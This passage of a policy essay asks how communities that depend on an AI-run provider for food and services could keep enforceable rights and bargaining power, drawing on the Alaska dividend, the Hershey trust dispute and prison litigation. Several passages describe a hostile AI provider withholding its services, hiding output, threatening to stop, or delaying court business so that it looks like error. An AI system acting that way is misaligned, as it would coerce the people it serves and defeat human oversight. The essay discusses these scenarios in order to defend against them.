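A town that owned the power station, warehouses and farmland could lease them to the provider and, unlike a shareholder, take them back if the provider broke the terms. But taking them back would be of little use if nobody in the town could run the kitchens without the provider's AI.

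Cooperatives would give this control to the recipients themselves. Rural Americans have owned their electricity suppliers through cooperatives since the 1930s, and members elect the boards. But the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for local ownership, found in 2016 that in most of these cooperatives fewer than a tenth of members voted. Reliable service gives members little reason to take part. In a cooperative run by AI, members could lose real control to the system that writes the board's papers, without anyone planning it.

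| What recipients hold | What they have if the provider turns hostile | How the provider could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| An unconditional income from elsewhere | Money for another supplier | By being the only supplier |
| Shares, or a public fund that owns them | Votes on directors and a claim to any dividends | By paying no dividends, or ignoring the vote if no court acts |
| A tax on AI output | Whatever the state passes on | By hiding its output or threatening to stop |
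| Control of land, power and warehouses | The things themselves | By withdrawing the AI that runs them |

The last form depends least on other people. A town that already has the grain only needs somebody to unlock the door, whereas a shareholder needs a registrar, a court and a bailiff.

### The Alaska dividend

Whatever its form, the right's place in the law also matters. The British magazine Prospect asks what an American AI fund would be for, noting that Norway's oil fund supports a generous welfare state while Alaska's sends each resident about $1,000 a year. Alaska's payment proved insecure in 2016.

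Voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. At least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from minerals must go into it, and nobody can spend the principal without another amendment. The legislature set up the dividend by ordinary law. Under the statutory formula, the state takes 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years and divides half of that among eligible residents. The first dividends, in 1982, were $1,000 each.

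In 2016 Alaska's legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends. Governor Bill Walker, who faced a large deficit after oil prices fell, used his veto to cut this to $696 million. Overriding him required three-quarters of the legislators, and they didn't hold a vote on it. Each eligible resident got $1,022, about half what people had expected.

A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, without a yearly decision that a governor could veto. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), because the amendment made an exception for mineral revenue going into the fund but not for income coming out of it. The legislature therefore had to approve the dividend every year, as it had done since 1982, and the governor could veto it. *Alaska Supreme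 Court upholds PFD veto*, in the Juneau Empire, included one reaction that governors and legislators could now ignore a law that required them to pay.

Nobody involved was hostile to Alaskans, who had jobs, votes and the freedom to move. In 2018 they elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised full dividends. The legislature kept approving less than the formula required, and the 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same nominal amount as in 1982. So voting alone didn't restore money that people had thought was theirs. Still, the state has paid a dividend every year, and the principal, which voters had protected in the constitution, is intact.

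Alaska could protect the dividend in the same way, but there is a reasonable argument against doing so. The framers of the state's constitution called the permanent commitment of revenue "a fiscal evil" because it takes spending decisions away from elected officials. In a bad year, a guaranteed dividend might take money from schools. An AI-run provider would face the same problem after a failed harvest, when a fixed right to 110 for everyone might leave it unable to give more to the sick.

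### The chocolate company that the town would not let go

The residents of Hershey, the Pennsylvania town where the 1937 sit-down strike took place, had no legal right to the chocolate company they depended on, yet they kept it. A trust that Milton Hershey had set up for his orphans' school controlled the company. In 2002 the trust had more than half of its money in the company's shares, and its trustees decided to sell them to spread the risk. When the news came out on July 25, the share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Residents expected a buyer to close the old factory.

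They put up yard signs, held a rally and called their campaign "Derail the Sale". Klick and Sitkoff (2008) follow the dispute day by day in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor. His office had urged the trust to diversify, but once the protests began he opposed the sale, as did his rival. On September 4 a local judge barred the trustees from agreeing to any sale until he ruled on Fisher's objections. On September 17 the trustees voted ten to seven to reject all the bids. The highest bid, $12.5 billion, came from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley, which had promised to keep the local factories open.

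The trust deed named the school as beneficiary and gave the trustees full power over investments. Fisher relied instead on the attorney general's duty to protect the public's interest in charities. A majority of the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania upheld the temporary order in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002), without deciding whether this duty allowed him to stop an otherwise lawful sale. Judge Pellegrini, dissenting, thought Fisher was behaving like an extra trustee. Many lawyers had expected the court to side with the trustees, who gave up on the sale the day before it ruled.

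The residents won largely because two candidates for governor wanted their votes. One of them, Fisher, claimed in advertisements to have saved more than 6,000 jobs. The clear legal rule came afterward, in November, when Pennsylvania began to require trustees in this position to consider the local community and to warn the attorney general and the company's employees before selling control. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove that the sale is necessary. The protection has lasted. When Mondelez offered $23 billion for the company in 2016, Fortune (2016) noted that the attorney general still had a say in any change of ownership.

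The victory may have been expensive for the children. Klick and Sitkoff estimate from share price movements that blocking the sale cost all shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. They treat the $2.7 billion as a loss to society. That seems too strong, because part of a buyer's gain might have come from cutting jobs in Hershey. But the company announced layoffs in 2007 anyway, and by 2008 its shareholders had earned almost nothing in five years, while Nestlé's had earned 19% a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hershey Co losing money while preserving its trust* (2008). The school's former pupils couldn't challenge the trustees, because the state's highest court held in 2006 that their association had no standing to sue.

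An AI trustee with a legal duty to its recipients could end up in a similar dispute. The official who enforced the duty would be tempted to favor the recipients who could vote for him and to present their interest as the public interest.

### When the enforcer needs dinner too

Fisher could challenge the trustees because he didn't depend on them for food or housing. The main objection to relying on rights is that the people who would enforce them may also depend on the provider. The same objection applied to a court-ordered breakup.

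Every judge already depends on other people for food, but those people are thousands of farmers and shopkeepers who can't easily act together, and none of them alone could cut off a court's food. Suppose three bodies can each enforce a right, and each has an even chance of standing up to the provider. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 87.5%. If they all depend on the provider and give way to the same threat, the chance is only 50%, and adding a fourth body with the same dependence wouldn't raise it.

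If the provider's software kept the shareholder register and scheduled court hearings, the provider might not need threats to stop people from exercising their rights. It could use delays that looked like ordinary mistakes.

### Acting early, spreading supply and keeping stores

The usual reply is to secure the rights while people still have votes and jobs to bargain with. Irwin and colleagues urge this for token taxes, and Alaska gives it some support, since voters barred the state from spending its oil fund's principal before most of the oil money arrived. The year 2026 looks like a good time to try, because most Americans favour a public stake and AI companies are proposing wealth funds. But a later government could repeal a promise of money, so people would do better to use their leverage now to get things that will still give them leverage later, such as farmland and voting control.

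Dividing supply among several providers would help the enforcer as well as the recipients, because a court that bought its food from five enterprises could rule against any one of them. Less spare capacity is also needed as the number of providers grows. If one of *n* equal providers stops, the others have to expand by 1/(*n* − 1), which is 100% with two providers, 50% with three and 25% with five. Dividing supply works only if the providers don't share a model or a warehouse, and if somebody stops them from merging. Drago and Laine would spread AI much further, with systems that answer to individual users, so that everyone has some control in the AI economy, but people who had such systems might still need somebody else's land to grow food on.

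People could stockpile food fairly cheaply. About 250 kilograms of wheat could feed an adult for a year, though the diet would be very monotonous, and it costs around $60 at a wholesale price of $250 a tonne. Storage and milling would add to that, but Finland already keeps several months' supply of grain in reserve. A reserve gives people time to plant crops or find another supplier. It would have to be on land the provider didn't own, in a building people could open without the provider's robots. A town could also keep a copy of an openly available AI model on its own computers, to advise beginners on farming and plumbing if the provider cut them off.

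These measures would limit how much a hostile provider could take away, and they would let a judge rule against the provider without losing access to food. None of them would give recipients as much as the provider does in a good year.

### Prisoners and pensioners abroad

California's prisoners come fairly close to showing that rights can hold for people who can't vote, leave or withhold anything that matters, even against someone who wants to break those rights. They depend on the state for food, housing and medical care, and they can't vote or go elsewhere. In 2005 a federal judge found that bad care was needlessly killing a prisoner every six or seven days. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order to reduce the overcrowding behind the bad care, and California met the limit in 2015, fourteen years after the prisoners had sued. The prisoners won without bargaining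 power because the federal judges didn't depend on California's prisons, though many prisoners died waiting.

The treatment of British pensioners abroad suggests that a legal right to a pension doesn't fully replace bargaining power. Britain raises the state pension every year, but about 450,000 people who have retired to countries such as Canada and Australia don't get the increases. Retirees in the United States do, because a treaty requires it. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a challenge to the policy in 2010. Until 2024, Britons also lost their vote after fifteen years abroad. The government's interest in saving money explains the policy at least as well as the lost votes do, but the retirees who got the increases had another government to bargain for them.

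Neither case involves a court that depends on the provider, but old eviction records from the coalfields might. Some local magistrates there rented from the coal company or worked for it, while judges in the county towns generally didn't. If the dependent magistrates ruled for tenants about as often in similar cases, and the companies obeyed them, that would suggest legal rights hold up better than the objection assumes. If tenants won only before judges whom the company didn't house, it would be sensible to secure independent housing for judges before signing any contract for total provision.
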